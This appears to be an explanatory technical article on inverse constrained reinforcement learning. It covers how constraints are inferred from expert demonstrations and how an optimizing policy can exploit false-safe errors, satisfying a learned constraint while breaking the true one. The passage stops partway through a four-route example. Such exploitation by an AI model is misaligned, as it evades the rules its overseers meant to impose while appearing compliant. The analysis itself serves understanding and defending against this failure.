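# How policies exploit learned constraints outside the demonstrations

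## Learning a constraint from demonstrations

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning (ICRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that use recordings of an expert's behavior to infer which rules the expert obeys. Engineers use it when a task's goal is easy to write down but its restrictions are not. For example, a driver wants to arrive soon, which is easy to score, but she also keeps a gap to the car ahead that depends on speed, traffic and weather, and nobody has a formula for that gap.

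*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021; usually cited as Malik et al.) illustrates the inference with a cartoon. Two bridges lead towards a goal, and an agent earns more reward the sooner it arrives. The lower bridge is on the shorter route, but there is a lion on it. The expert knows about the lion and takes the longer route over the upper bridge. The learner trains in a simulator that has no lion, so a policy that maximizes reward there crosses the lower bridge, where the lion would eat the agent in the real world. Because the expert gave up reward by taking the longer route, presumably for a reason, the learner concludes that the lower bridge is forbidden, though it never learns why.

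### The constrained decision problem

At each time step the agent is in a state $s$ (for a robot, its position and speed) and takes an action $a$. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function $r(s,a)$ scores each step. A run of states and actions is a trajectory, $\tau$. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, with a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 that makes later steps count for less. The constrained version adds a non-negative cost $c(s,a)$ and a budget $\varepsilon$:

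$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le \varepsilon$$

If $\varepsilon = 0$, the constraint is hard. Costs cannot be negative, so the policy must never take an action with a positive cost. If $\varepsilon > 0$, the constraint is soft. The budget then limits the average cost, so a policy may enter very costly states if it does so rarely enough, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. Anwar and colleagues consider only hard constraints, reasoning that safety rules and physical limits are often hard.

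The same constraint can also be written in terms of the policy's occupancy, which is how often the policy visits each state and action, with later steps discounted. Up to a constant factor, the expected cost is the sum of occupancy times cost over all states and actions. An error in the cost of an action therefore affects the constraint only in proportion to how often the policy takes that action.

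In the inverse problem, the learner has the demonstrations, the reward, a budget and usually a simulator, but not the true cost $c^*$, which is 1 when an action breaks the expert's rule and 0 otherwise.

### From demonstrations to a feasibility network

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, put the inference on a statistical footing. They assume an expert who is good but not perfect. Among the trajectories that the rules permit, the expert produces each with a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta r(\tau))$, where $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $\beta$ measures how close the expert comes to optimal behavior. This is the maximum-entropy model, and in this form it holds for environments where actions have certain outcomes. For $N$ demonstrations and a candidate set $C$ of forbidden states and actions,

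$$p(\mathcal{D}\,|\,C) = \frac{1}{Z_C^N}\prod_{i=1}^N e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}\,\mathbb{1}_C(\tau_i)$$

Here $\mathbb{1}_C(\tau)$ is 1 if $C$ permits the trajectory and 0 if not, and $Z_C$ is the sum of $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over all permitted trajectories. The rewards of the demonstrations are fixed, so $C$ affects the likelihood only through these two terms. If $C$ forbids anything the expert did, the likelihood is zero. Otherwise the likelihood grows as $Z_C$ shrinks. $Z_C$ shrinks most when $C$ rules out high-reward trajectories that the expert never took, while forbidding a part of the map that only low-reward trajectories visit barely changes it.

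Suppose the lower route is worth 10 and the upper one 9, with $\beta = 1$ and no other routes. An unrestricted expert would take the upper bridge with probability $e^9/(e^9+e^{10})$, or about 0.27. The probability that ten demonstrations in a row use the upper bridge would then be about two in a million, compared with 1 if the lower bridge is forbidden.

Scobee and Sastry search for the set greedily, one constraint at a time, which requires finitely many states and known transition probabilities. Anwar and colleagues replace the set with a neural network, the feasibility network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$ with parameters $\theta$. Its output lies between 0 and 1 and estimates whether an action is permitted in a state. The feasibility of a trajectory, $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is the product over its steps, so a single step near zero drags the whole trajectory down. The learned cost is $\hat c = 1-\zeta_\theta$.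 With the network in place of the indicator, the average log-likelihood becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\big[\beta r(\tau_i) + \log \zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\big] - \log\int e^{\beta r(\tau)}\zeta_\theta(\tau)\,d\tau$$

and its gradient, with $g_\theta(\tau)$ short for the gradient of $\log\zeta_\theta(\tau)$, is a difference of two averages, the first over the demonstrations and the second over the trajectories of a policy $\pi_\theta$:

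$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[g_\theta(\tau)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[g_\theta(\tau)\big]$$

The derivative of the integral is manageable, even though the integral itself looks intractable. Each trajectory's share of the integral equals the probability that $\pi_\theta$, the maximum-entropy policy under the current learned constraint, produces that trajectory. The second term is therefore an average that can be estimated by running the policy. The trajectories sampled this way are called nominal trajectories. The update raises feasibility on the expert's trajectories and lowers it on the nominal ones.

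In the bridge example, suppose the network gives the lower route a feasibility of $q$ and the upper route 1. The policy then takes the lower route with probability $qe/(1+qe)$, which is 0.73 when $q = 1$, 0.21 when $q = 0.1$ and 0.03 when $q = 0.01$. The downward push on $\log q$ equals this probability, so it fades as the policy stops taking that route. Xu and Liu (2024) note in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that once the policy matches the expert, the gradient is zero and learning stops. A state that neither the expert nor the policy has visited does not appear in the gradient, so its feasibility changes during training only because it shares the network's weights with states that do appear.

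This makes the network close to a classifier of visits. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) formulates the constraint update as a search for the function that best separates the states the learned policy visits from those the expert visits. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) describes feasibility as the probability that an action is safe, "i.e., within the support of the distribution of expert demonstration". But an action can be safe and still be missing from every demonstration, and the gradient reflects safety only through where the expert and the learned policy went.

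### Alternating between policy and constraint

Computing the gradient requires trajectories from a policy that obeys the current constraint, and that policy depends on the constraint network. Training therefore alternates between updating the policy and updating the network.

In the policy step the network stays fixed and the policy trains on

$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\,\max_\pi\; J(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\mathcal{H}(\pi) - \lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[\hat c(\tau)] - \varepsilon\big)$$

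where $J$ is the expected reward and $\mathcal{H}$ the policy's entropy, a bonus for randomness that keeps it in line with the maximum-entropy model. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ works as a price per unit of learned cost. It rises while the policy is over budget and falls while the policy is under it. Anwar and colleagues could not set the budget to exactly zero, because the network's output never quite reaches 1. Every action has a small learned cost, and a budget of zero would rule out every policy. They use a very small positive number instead, so the hard constraint they set out to learn is, during training, a slightly soft one.

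In the constraint step, they run the new policy to collect nominal trajectories, then update $\theta$ with the gradient above and a regularizer that favors few constraints. Training a policy is slow, so they make several updates on trajectories from one policy. To correct for the resulting mismatch, they reweight each step by the ratio of its new feasibility to its old one, and they stop updating when the policy implied by the updated network differs too much from the old policy. Their ablations on a simulated running robot show that both precautions matter.

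The survey by Liu and colleagues illustrates the loop on a small grid. The first policy goes straight to the goal, but the expert's path bends, so the learner marks the region that the policy crossed and the expert avoided as constrained. The next policy goes around that region but strays from the expert's path somewhere else, and the learner marks that place too. This continues until the policy reproduces the demonstrations. In each round, the learner marks only places that the latest policy visited.

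The procedure works for the policy trained alongside the constraint network. Anwar and colleagues tested it on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Ant (which has 113 state dimensions), that earn reward for the distance they cover. Moving backwards is the easier way to do that, and the hidden constraint forbids going back beyond a certain line. Policies trained inside the loop reached expert-level performance, whereas policies trained against an ordinary binary classifier of expert and nominal trajectories did much worse. In a separate test, Anwar and colleagues gave the finished network to a different agent.

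### Why the reward has to be known

*Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues, 2023) divides the states an expert never visits into those that are forbidden and those that are allowed but give little reward. Demonstrations alone can't distinguish the two, because many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same behavior. ICRL methods generally avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known. The learner can then compute how much reward the expert would have received on a route it avoided. If that is more than the expert actually received, low reward can't explain why the expert avoided the route.

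Scobee and Sastry suggest two sources for this reward. It can be a generic statement of the task, such as minimizing time to the goal, or it can be learned from behavior recorded before the constraint existed. In their experiment with people, they learned a reward from humans walking through an empty space, then used it to detect an obstacle they had added. Anwar and colleagues argue that most tasks have the form "do this while not doing these other things", and that the "do this" part is usually easy to encode.

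People want to learn constraints in large part because they hope to reuse them under other rewards. Adding a penalty to the reward would be simpler and could produce the same behavior on the original task, but the behavior may change when the rewards do. An example from the survey applies to the bridges. A penalty of 1.1 on the lower bridge reduces its value from 10 to 8.9, below the upper route's 9, so it explains the expert's choice as well as a prohibition does. If the task changes so that the upper route is worth only 8.8, an agent with the penalty crosses the lower bridge, while an agent with the constraint still avoids it.

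If the stated reward leaves out something the expert cares about, such as a smoother road, a method that assumes the reward is known will attribute the resulting detour to a constraint. The survey covers several methods that infer reward and constraint together, but warns that this compounds the ambiguity. One of them gets a unique constraint only by assuming that both functions are linear in their parameters. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026), which appeared this month, still takes the reward as known in its main setting and leaves the unknown case to an appendix.

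### What the data covers

The survey groups methods by the simplifying assumption they drop. The earliest methods assume deterministic environments. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the likelihood to stochastic environments by using causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what the expert knows at that step. Baert and colleagues extend this to continuous states and actions. Other methods do not assume a known reward, or learn from several experts at once. The survey's table also classifies how much of the environment the demonstrations cover, with twelve entries marked "full" and six marked "partial". But the survey says that demonstrations necessarily have limited coverage, so most of the listed methods do not address a problem that nearly every application will have.

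"Coverage" can mean the demonstration support, which is the states and actions in the expert's data, or the training coverage, which also includes everything the nominal trajectories have visited. In the cartoon, the demonstration support includes only the upper bridge, while the training coverage includes the lower bridge as well. A third bridge far upstream would be outside both, because the detour would never be worth it for the expert or any nominal policy. Zhang and colleagues describe ICRL as getting its coverage beyond the expert from additional behavior data, and they object that collecting such data online can mean breaking the constraint the learner is trying to infer. This extra coverage follows the learner's own reward-seeking, so it extends little beyond the places that looked attractive under that reward during training.

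The network's uncertainty about the third bridge is epistemic, meaning that it comes from too little data, and one informative observation could remove it. Xu and Liu call the randomness of the environment aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a gust of wind may push a careful walker off the upper bridge, and more demonstrations would not prevent that. Both kinds of uncertainty can lead to a broken rule, but when the wind is the cause, the learned constraint may be entirely correct.

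The network will still output a value for the third bridge, and that value can be wrong in two directions. A false-forbidden error is a high learned cost for a permitted state or action. It makes the policy needlessly cautious and tends to reduce reward, which the learner can measure. A false-safe error is a low learned cost for a forbidden state or action. For example, if training has lowered feasibility only around the lower bridge, the network may give the third bridge a safe value even if there is a second lion upstream.

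A false-safe error does no harm while the policy stays away from it. Suppose, though, that someone freezes the network and uses it to train another agent, whose goal lies just across the third bridge. That agent gains reward by crossing. Constraint exploitation is this case, in which a policy $\pi$ collects reward through false-safe errors so that the learned constraint holds and the true one does not:

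$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t\hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\varepsilon \quad\text{while}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^*(s_t,a_t)\Big]>\varepsilon$$

The definition requires only an optimizer and an error that the optimizer can reach, so the policy need not have any intent. The learner cannot evaluate the right-hand inequality because it never observes $c^*$, and with human drivers the researchers cannot either. The benchmark by Liu and colleagues therefore adds constraints to its environments by hand, trains artificial experts to obey them, and scores each method by how often its policy breaks the added constraint and how much reward the policy collects before the first violation.

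## What demonstrations leave undetermined

If the expert had no reason to visit a place, the demonstrations don't show whether it is forbidden. For example, an agent in a small grid starts in the bottom-left cell and has to reach the bottom-right one. It can move up, down, left or right, with a penalty of 1 per move. The expert knows that cells A and B are forbidden, but the learner does not.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
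|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| top | | | B | | |
| middle | | | | | |
| bottom | start | | A | | goal |

The straight route through A takes four moves, the route along the middle row takes six, and the route along the top row, through B, takes eight. The expert uses the middle row. Avoiding A made its route two moves longer, so, as with the lower bridge, the learner can conclude that something on the straight route is forbidden. The expert would have avoided B even if B were allowed, because the route through it is two moves longer than the middle row. Its absence from B is therefore no evidence of a prohibition.

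### Avoidance under temptation

Yue, Li and Liu (2024) turn this reasoning into a test in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. For each state and action, they compute the reward advantage, which is how much the expert's total reward would change if it took that action once and then returned to its usual policy. An action the expert never takes violates the constraint if its advantage is positive. If its advantage is zero or negative, they call it non-critical and add nothing to the constraint. Stepping into A from the left has an advantage of 2, while no step into B has a positive advantage.

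When Yue and colleagues explain their grid pictures, they conclude that a route must be forbidden if it earns exactly as much as the expert's and the expert never uses it. Their lemma, however, counts such actions as non-critical. The stricter conclusion holds only if the expert spreads its choices over all equally good routes. If a driver always takes the same one of two equally good roads, we can't tell whether the other is forbidden.

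The test fixes only the sign of a cost, so many cost functions pass it. Yue and colleagues therefore narrow these to the ones that forbid as little as possible, and aim to recover all of those. Liu and colleagues, in their benchmark, describe the goal of ICRL in general as finding the minimum constraint set that best explains the expert. Preferring minimal constraints is a sensible convention, but it is not evidence that everything else is permitted. In the grid, following this convention means labeling B as permitted, which is a false-safe error.

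This assumes an expert who never takes a worse route. The maximum-entropy expert from the previous section sometimes does, so its absence from B is only weak evidence that B is forbidden. Suppose there are only the three routes and $\beta = 1$. Ten demonstrations along the middle row are then about 570 million times more likely if A is forbidden than if nothing is, and forbidding B as well multiplies the likelihood by another 3.6. For a more careful expert with $\beta = 3$, that last factor drops to 1.03. This expert would take the top route about once in 400 trips if it were permitted, so the learner would need many hundreds of demonstrations that avoid B before they were strong evidence that B is forbidden.

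### Safe, unsafe and undetermined

Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, track everything the data leave open. They divide the map into cells and apply two rules. Every cell on a demonstration is safe, and every trajectory that the expert could have taken and that scores better on the expert's objective contains at least one unsafe cell. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the second rule for short detours. If a few different steps, followed by the best permitted continuation, would beat a globally optimal expert, at least one of those steps must break the constraint. Otherwise the expert would have had a better permitted plan.

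Before any data, the grid's 15 cells allow $2^{15}$, or 32,768, candidate sets of forbidden cells. Suppose the first demonstration goes up, along the whole middle row and down. Only the straight route is shorter, so at least one of the three cells between start and goal must be unsafe, but the learner cannot tell which. That leaves 224 candidates. A second demonstration that goes up in column 2 and comes down in column 4 shows that the cells on either side of A are safe, so A must be unsafe. The 32 remaining candidates are the different ways to label the five top cells safe or unsafe. More demonstrations between the same start and goal won't reduce that number, because an optimal expert never enters the top row.

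Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, define the resulting regions explicitly. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the collection of all candidate sets $C$ that fit the demonstrations. In this notation,

$$\text{guaranteed unsafe} = \bigcap_{C\in\mathcal{F}} C, \qquad \text{undetermined} = \bigcup_{C\in\mathcal{F}} C \;\setminus\; \bigcap_{C\in\mathcal{F}} C$$

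and everything outside the union is guaranteed safe. (Their own term "possibly unsafe" covers the whole union, including the states that are certainly unsafe.) After two demonstrations on the grid, A is guaranteed unsafe, the other nine cells in the lower two rows are guaranteed safe, and the top row is undetermined.

The 2018 paper includes a similar exercise on a five-by-five grid with a U-shaped obstacle and diagonal moves. Four demonstrations reduce about 33.5 million candidate sets to 256 if the learner uses only the safe cells, and to 3 if it also uses the lower-cost trajectories. The learner cannot distinguish those three because two cells remain uncertain and no task has a lower-cost route that passes through only one of them.

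Chou and colleagues also prove a limit on which states a learner can be sure are unsafe. If the system moves at most $\Delta x$ per time step, these guaranteed-unsafe states all lie within $\Delta x$ of the obstacle's edge. A trajectory that goes deeper has to pass through other unsafe states, and any of those could explain why the expert avoided it. The cost function shrinks this set further. When the expert minimizes path length, dipping briefly into an obstacle along a long straight edge doesn't shorten the path, so the cells there stay undetermined. In their experiments, the guaranteed-unsafe set tended to be much smaller than the true unsafe set.

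Assumptions about the unsafe region's shape help determine where it lies. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) searches over the parameters of a known type of region and gives guarantees on how conservative the result is. If the obstacle has to be a single box, for example, the space between two unsafe points must also be unsafe. But the demonstrations may still not determine all of the box's edges. In an illustration from the 2020 paper, one demonstration and two further safe states leave the upper edges uncertain.

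Chou and colleagues let a robot plan through states that the demonstrations leave undetermined, weighing the possible constraints by probability. They argue that staying inside the guaranteed-safe set is impractical in most realistic cases, because that set can be so small or disconnected that it contains no plan. In a cluttered home, for example, nobody can certify a robot arm's new movement as safe unless the demonstrations come up against each of the many constraints there. To calculate the probabilities, they assume a demonstration is equally likely under every constraint for which it is locally optimal. Applying Bayes' rule then eliminates the constraints that don't fit and rescales the rest, which keep the same relative probabilities they had in the prior.

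### What fixes the network's output there

A feasibility network has no explicit prior, but it still outputs a number for every cell in the top row. If it were a table with a separate entry for each cell, B would keep its initial value throughout training. Anwar and colleagues initialize their network at random. With small random weights, an output between 0 and 1 typically starts around one half, which is a learned cost far above their tiny budget. A table with those initial values would therefore mark the whole top row as forbidden. In a real network, the cells share weights, so training on the lower rows also moves the output for B in a direction that nobody chose.

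How the network's output changes away from the data depends partly on the architecture. A network with the common ReLU activation is piecewise linear before the final sigmoid, which maps its output to between 0 and 1. Along a straight line leading away from the data, the last linear piece continues forever, so the output tends to 0 or 1 unless that piece's slope is zero. The network's outputs are therefore usually most extreme where it has no data. This can help in the HalfCheetah experiment, where the robot must not go back beyond $x = -3$, because a slope that separates the two sides near that boundary keeps feasibility low at $x = -100$. On the expert's side, the same slope pushes feasibility towards 1, so a second forbidden zone far ahead would get a high feasibility score too.

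The choice of inputs determines which states a constraint network treats as similar. Anwar and colleagues wanted to reuse a constraint from the Ant robot on the Point robot, whose state lacks most of Ant's variables. They retrained the network on the x and y coordinates alone, so its output at a given position was the same for every speed and posture. That is harmless for a rule about position, but a network with these inputs could not represent a speed limit.

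The regularizer of Anwar and colleagues is meant to keep the network from forbidding too much:

$$R(\theta) = -\delta\sum_{\tau\in\mathcal{D}\cup\mathcal{S}}\big|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)\big|$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations, $\mathcal{S}$ the set of current nominal trajectories, and $\delta$ a constant below 1. The regularizer rewards outputs near 1 and was added because a network with limited data tends to overfit. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that, without some preference for fewer constraints, forbidding everything the demonstrations don't cover is a trivial solution. On the grid, that solution would be right about B and wrong about the other four top cells. But the regularizer sums only over trajectories that the expert or the current policy produced, so it has no term for B if none of them enters B. It works like a rule that everything is permitted until shown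 otherwise, but only where there is already data.

A learned constraint can therefore be too strict or too lenient where the demonstrations leave it undetermined. Anwar and colleagues compared ICRL with baselines including GAIL-Constraint, which adapts a well-known imitation-learning method. The two performed equally well on the original Ant task, but their constraints had different effects when transferred to the Point robot, which earns reward for moving in a circle, and to an Ant with two disabled legs. With the ICRL constraint, both agents reached expert-level performance. With the GAIL-Constraint constraint, they broke no rules but earned less reward than agents trained to ignore the constraint, which suggests that the baseline had forbidden too much.

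Zhang and colleagues report that the same method learned a constraint that was too strict for one robot and too loose for another. They tested ICSDICE, which learns constraints from fixed recordings of expert and suboptimal behavior, on two robots that must not move back past $x = -3$. The method had to estimate only the position of that line. It placed the line at $-1.23$ for HalfCheetah, forbidding almost 1.8 units of permitted ground, and at $-3.99$ for an Ant robot, permitting about one unit of forbidden ground. A constraint represented by a neural network can be wrong in far more ways than one represented by a single number, and a policy that optimizes against it won't encounter both kinds of error equally often.

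### States from which failure is inevitable

Even unlimited data may not be enough to recover the rule the expert had in mind. Suppose a car can brake at 5 meters per second squared and drives at 20 meters per second towards a wall that blocks the whole road. It needs 40 meters to stop, so if it is still going that fast 30 meters from the wall, it has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing. Control engineers call the states in which failure has already happened the failure set. The backward reachable tube is the larger set of states from which failure is unavoidable.

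*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) proves that the same policies are best for avoiding the failure set and for avoiding the tube. An expert who never enters the failure set never enters the tube, because entering the tube makes failure unavoidable. A policy that stays out of the tube also stays out of the failure set, which lies inside it. Safe demonstrations therefore cannot show which of the two sets the expert was trying to avoid.

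Their main theorem describes what an ideal learner infers. A first policy trains with no constraint, and a classifier then learns to separate its states from the expert's. With $\rho$ for occupancy, the optimal classifier is

$$\hat c_1(s) = \log\frac{\rho_{\text{learner}}(s)}{\rho_{\text{expert}}(s)}$$

This cost has no upper limit, unlike one minus the output of a feasibility network. It is infinite exactly where the learner goes and the expert never does. Qadri and colleagues assume exact optimization and an entropy bonus that makes each policy visit every state its constraint allows. Under these assumptions, the unconstrained learner visits every state and the expert visits every state outside the tube, so the cost is infinite exactly inside the tube.

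On the grid, this assumption would settle the status of cell B, because an expert that visits every permitted state would eventually visit B if it were permitted. Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that such coverage is hard to guarantee in practice, but note that demonstrations from several tasks make it easier to approach. Their theorem idealizes the expert as taking every permitted route now and then, so enough data determines the whole map. The three sets of Chou and colleagues rest on the opposite idealization, an expert that never takes a worse route, which can leave most of the map undetermined however much data is collected.

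Qadri and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car that has to avoid a circular obstacle, using the method from *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). One version of the car was agile and the other had about half its control range. They computed the true tube for each car numerically and compared it with the constraint learned from about 200 tasks. The learned regions resembled the tubes, and the less agile car's region was larger. They attribute the remaining errors to parts of the state space that the experts barely covered. Covering those parts better would have meant training on more tasks, which would have taken too much computation. For a sufficiently agile system, the tube is almost identical to the obstacle. Experiments in this field commonly use agile systems, which in their view explains why researchers had assumed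 that the learned constraint was the failure set.

By the definition of true cost, the car 30 meters from the wall has not yet broken the rule, so a high learned cost there is a false-forbidden error. The error is harmless for that car, which needs 40 meters to stop and will hit the wall whatever it does. But a car with twice the braking power can stop in 20 meters. With the first car's constraint, it would avoid states between 20 and 40 meters from the wall that it could safely use.

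Qadri and colleagues find no harm in the reverse direction when the original system is so agile that its tube equals the failure set, because a policy trained for a less agile system then learns to allow for its own braking distance. A constraint from a moderately agile system makes the less agile one overcautious. In this analysis, overcaution is the only error unless the constraint leaves no feasible policy. But this result requires a policy that plans ahead. A monitor that checked only the current state against the more agile car's tube would let the less agile car keep going when it is 30 meters away and can no longer stop in time.

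### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Each of these inferences compares what the expert did with what a model predicts it would have done without the constraint. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies what happens when that model is wrong in inverse reinforcement learning, where the learner infers a reward from behavior. The learner assumes that rewards produce behavior by a rule $f$, such as noisy optimization, but the data come from a different rule $g$. Roughly, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ if every reward that explains the data under $f$ lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true one.

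Skalse and Abate mainly use a distance between rewards that is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies in the same order. The earlier *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) classed two rewards only as equivalent or not, so it did not measure how large an error was. Using the distance, they conclude that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

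Their theorems are about rewards in finite environments, not constraints, but they still give reason to worry about ICRL, which uses the same models of behavior. If the expert on the grid took the middle row out of habit, the learner would forbid a permitted cell. If the expert once broke the rule and cut through A, a learner that trusts every demonstration would mark A as safe, because the likelihood from the previous section rules out any candidate set that forbids something the expert did.

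Chou and colleagues allow for imperfect experts by assuming that a demonstration's cost is at most $1+\delta$ times that of the best permitted route. Only trajectories whose cost is below the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are then certainly unsafe. On the grid, with $\delta = 0.5$, the threshold is $6/1.5 = 4$ moves. The straight route takes exactly four, so the detour around A no longer proves that the straight route is unsafe. They also tested the method on people steering a car in a driving simulator. They treated trajectories with less than 90 percent of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, and assumed that the probability of being unsafe fell steadily to zero as the cost rose above that level. The error in the recovered constraint was the highest of all their experiments, as they had expected, since some trajectories may have been mislabeled.

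The known reward is also an assumption about the expert, and *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes it as often unrealistic. The paper's method assumes only that the demonstrations are safe. It represents each demonstrated policy by its average feature values and accepts a new policy only if its averages are a mixture of the demonstrated ones. If every cost is linear in the features, all accepted policies are guaranteed to be safe. But without a known reward, the method can't treat the expert's avoidance of a behavior as evidence that the behavior is unsafe, so the safety of all other policies stays undetermined.

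Constraints also make rewards harder to infer. Without constraints, a maximum-entropy expert's behavior determines its reward up to potential shaping, meaning changes to the reward that leave the ranking of policies unchanged. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that this no longer holds once a constraint restricts the expert. For example, a driver who always travels at exactly the speed limit would like to go faster, but her driving does not show how much faster.

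## How policy optimization finds underestimated costs

A false-safe error is harmless until a policy reaches it. Training a policy searches for states with high reward and low learned cost, and a forbidden state with high reward and a mistakenly low cost meets both criteria. The policy therefore reaches false-safe errors far more often than one would expect from their number in the network.

### What a policy's true cost consists of

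Liu and colleagues point out in their survey that a constraint is linear in the policy's occupancy. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the occupancy, scaled so that it sums to 1. Adding and subtracting the learned cost then splits the true cost of any policy into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c^*(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t \hat c(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,\big[c^*(s,a)-\hat c(s,a)\big]$$

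The last term is the expected underestimation. Training keeps the learned cost at or below the budget $\varepsilon$, so any true cost above the budget must come from underestimation, which training doesn't measure. The weights in the sum are the policy's own occupancies, so the same network can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another.

The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes small errors matter in long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it equals 100, so underestimating the cost by an average of 0.001 per step makes the true total cost 0.1 higher than the estimate.

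Because the sum has signs, high costs on permitted actions can cancel low costs on forbidden ones. To get an upper bound, keep only the underestimates and write $u(s,a) = \max(c^*(s,a)-\hat c(s,a),\,0)$. Let $\mu$ be the training distribution, meaning how often each state and action appears in the demonstrations and nominal trajectories together. Multiplying and dividing by $\mu$ gives

$$\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,u(s,a) \;\le\; \max_{s,a}\frac{\rho_\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \;\times\; \sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,u(s,a)$$

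The right side of the bound is the largest ratio of policy occupancy to training distribution, multiplied by the average underestimation in training. Suppose one forbidden action makes up a thousandth of the training data, the network gives it a cost of 0 instead of 1, and every other cost is right. The average underestimation in training is then only 0.001. A policy that always takes this action has a ratio of 1,000 and an average underestimation of 1, so the bound holds with equality.

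The average in training is also less informative than it looks. If the expert obeys a hard constraint, the true cost is zero on every demonstration, so the network can't underestimate it there. Within the training data, the network can underestimate costs only on nominal trajectories, where the steps that break the constraint are not labeled.

Outside the training coverage, $\mu$ is zero and the ratio is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. A single underestimate still cannot exceed 1, so the underestimation from those states is at most the share of its time that the policy spends in them. It reaches that limit if the states are all forbidden and the network gives them a cost of 0. In a space with many dimensions, like the 113 of the Ant robot, a new policy almost never visits exactly the same state as an old one, so whether a state counts as covered depends on how similar it has to be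 to the training data.

### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Selection makes estimates too low even if the network has no overall tendency to underestimate. Take several routes with true costs $c_i$, and let each estimate contain a random error $e_i$ that averages zero. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i\,(c_i+e_i)\big] \;\le\; \min_i\, c_i$$

This happens because the lowest estimate can't be higher than the estimate for the route with the lowest true cost, and that estimate is right on average.

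If ten routes each have a true cost of 0.5 and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 0.2, the lowest estimate averages about 0.19. The average is 0.39 with two routes and about zero with a hundred. (Real costs can't fall below zero, so the normal distribution is only a convenience here.) Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but the lowest is probably too low, and a fresh, independent estimate of that route's cost would average 0.5.

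A constrained policy, however, is optimized for the highest reward among routes whose estimated cost fits the budget, not for the lowest cost. With a budget of 0.1, a given route from this example passes if its error is below $-0.4$, which has a probability of 2.3 percent. The probability that at least one route passes is 21 percent for the ten routes and 90 percent for a hundred such routes. A wider search is therefore more likely to find a route that appears to fit the budget but doesn't.

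Optimization then picks the route with the highest reward among those that satisfy the learned constraint. If a permitted route is ruled out because its cost was overestimated, the policy takes the next best route and loses some reward. A forbidden route whose cost was underestimated can satisfy the constraint, and the policy will take it if it has a higher reward than the permitted routes. It often does, since people mostly need rules against actions that would otherwise increase reward.

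A neural network's errors aren't independent, because nearby states share weights and their estimated costs rise and fall together. This leaves fewer separate chances for an underestimate, but each underestimate covers a whole region, which is easier for a policy to find than a single state.

### Four routes

In a small example of the whole process, an agent can choose among four routes, which are unrelated to the cells of the earlier grid. Routes B and C are forbidden.

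| Route | Reward in training | Reward in the new task | Learned cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0.02 | 0 |
| B | 14 | 14 | 0.95 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 13 | 0.05 | 1 |
| E | 7 | 12 | 0.05 | 0 |

In training, the expert takes A and gives up 4 units of reward by avoiding B, so the learner has good evidence against B. Neither the expert nor the nominal policy has a reason to take C or E, which are worth less than A. Their learned cost of 0.05 comes from how the network interpolates and extrapolates from its data, and it happens to be about right for E but wrong for C.

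With a budget of 0.1, the policy trained alongside this network takes A. The policy earns as much reward as the expert and breaks no rules, so the constraint passes every test on the training task.

Now someone freezes the constraint and trains a policy on the new task. For a given price $\lambda$, the policy maximizes $r-\lambda\hat c$ plus the entropy bonus. Ignoring that bonus, training goes as follows:

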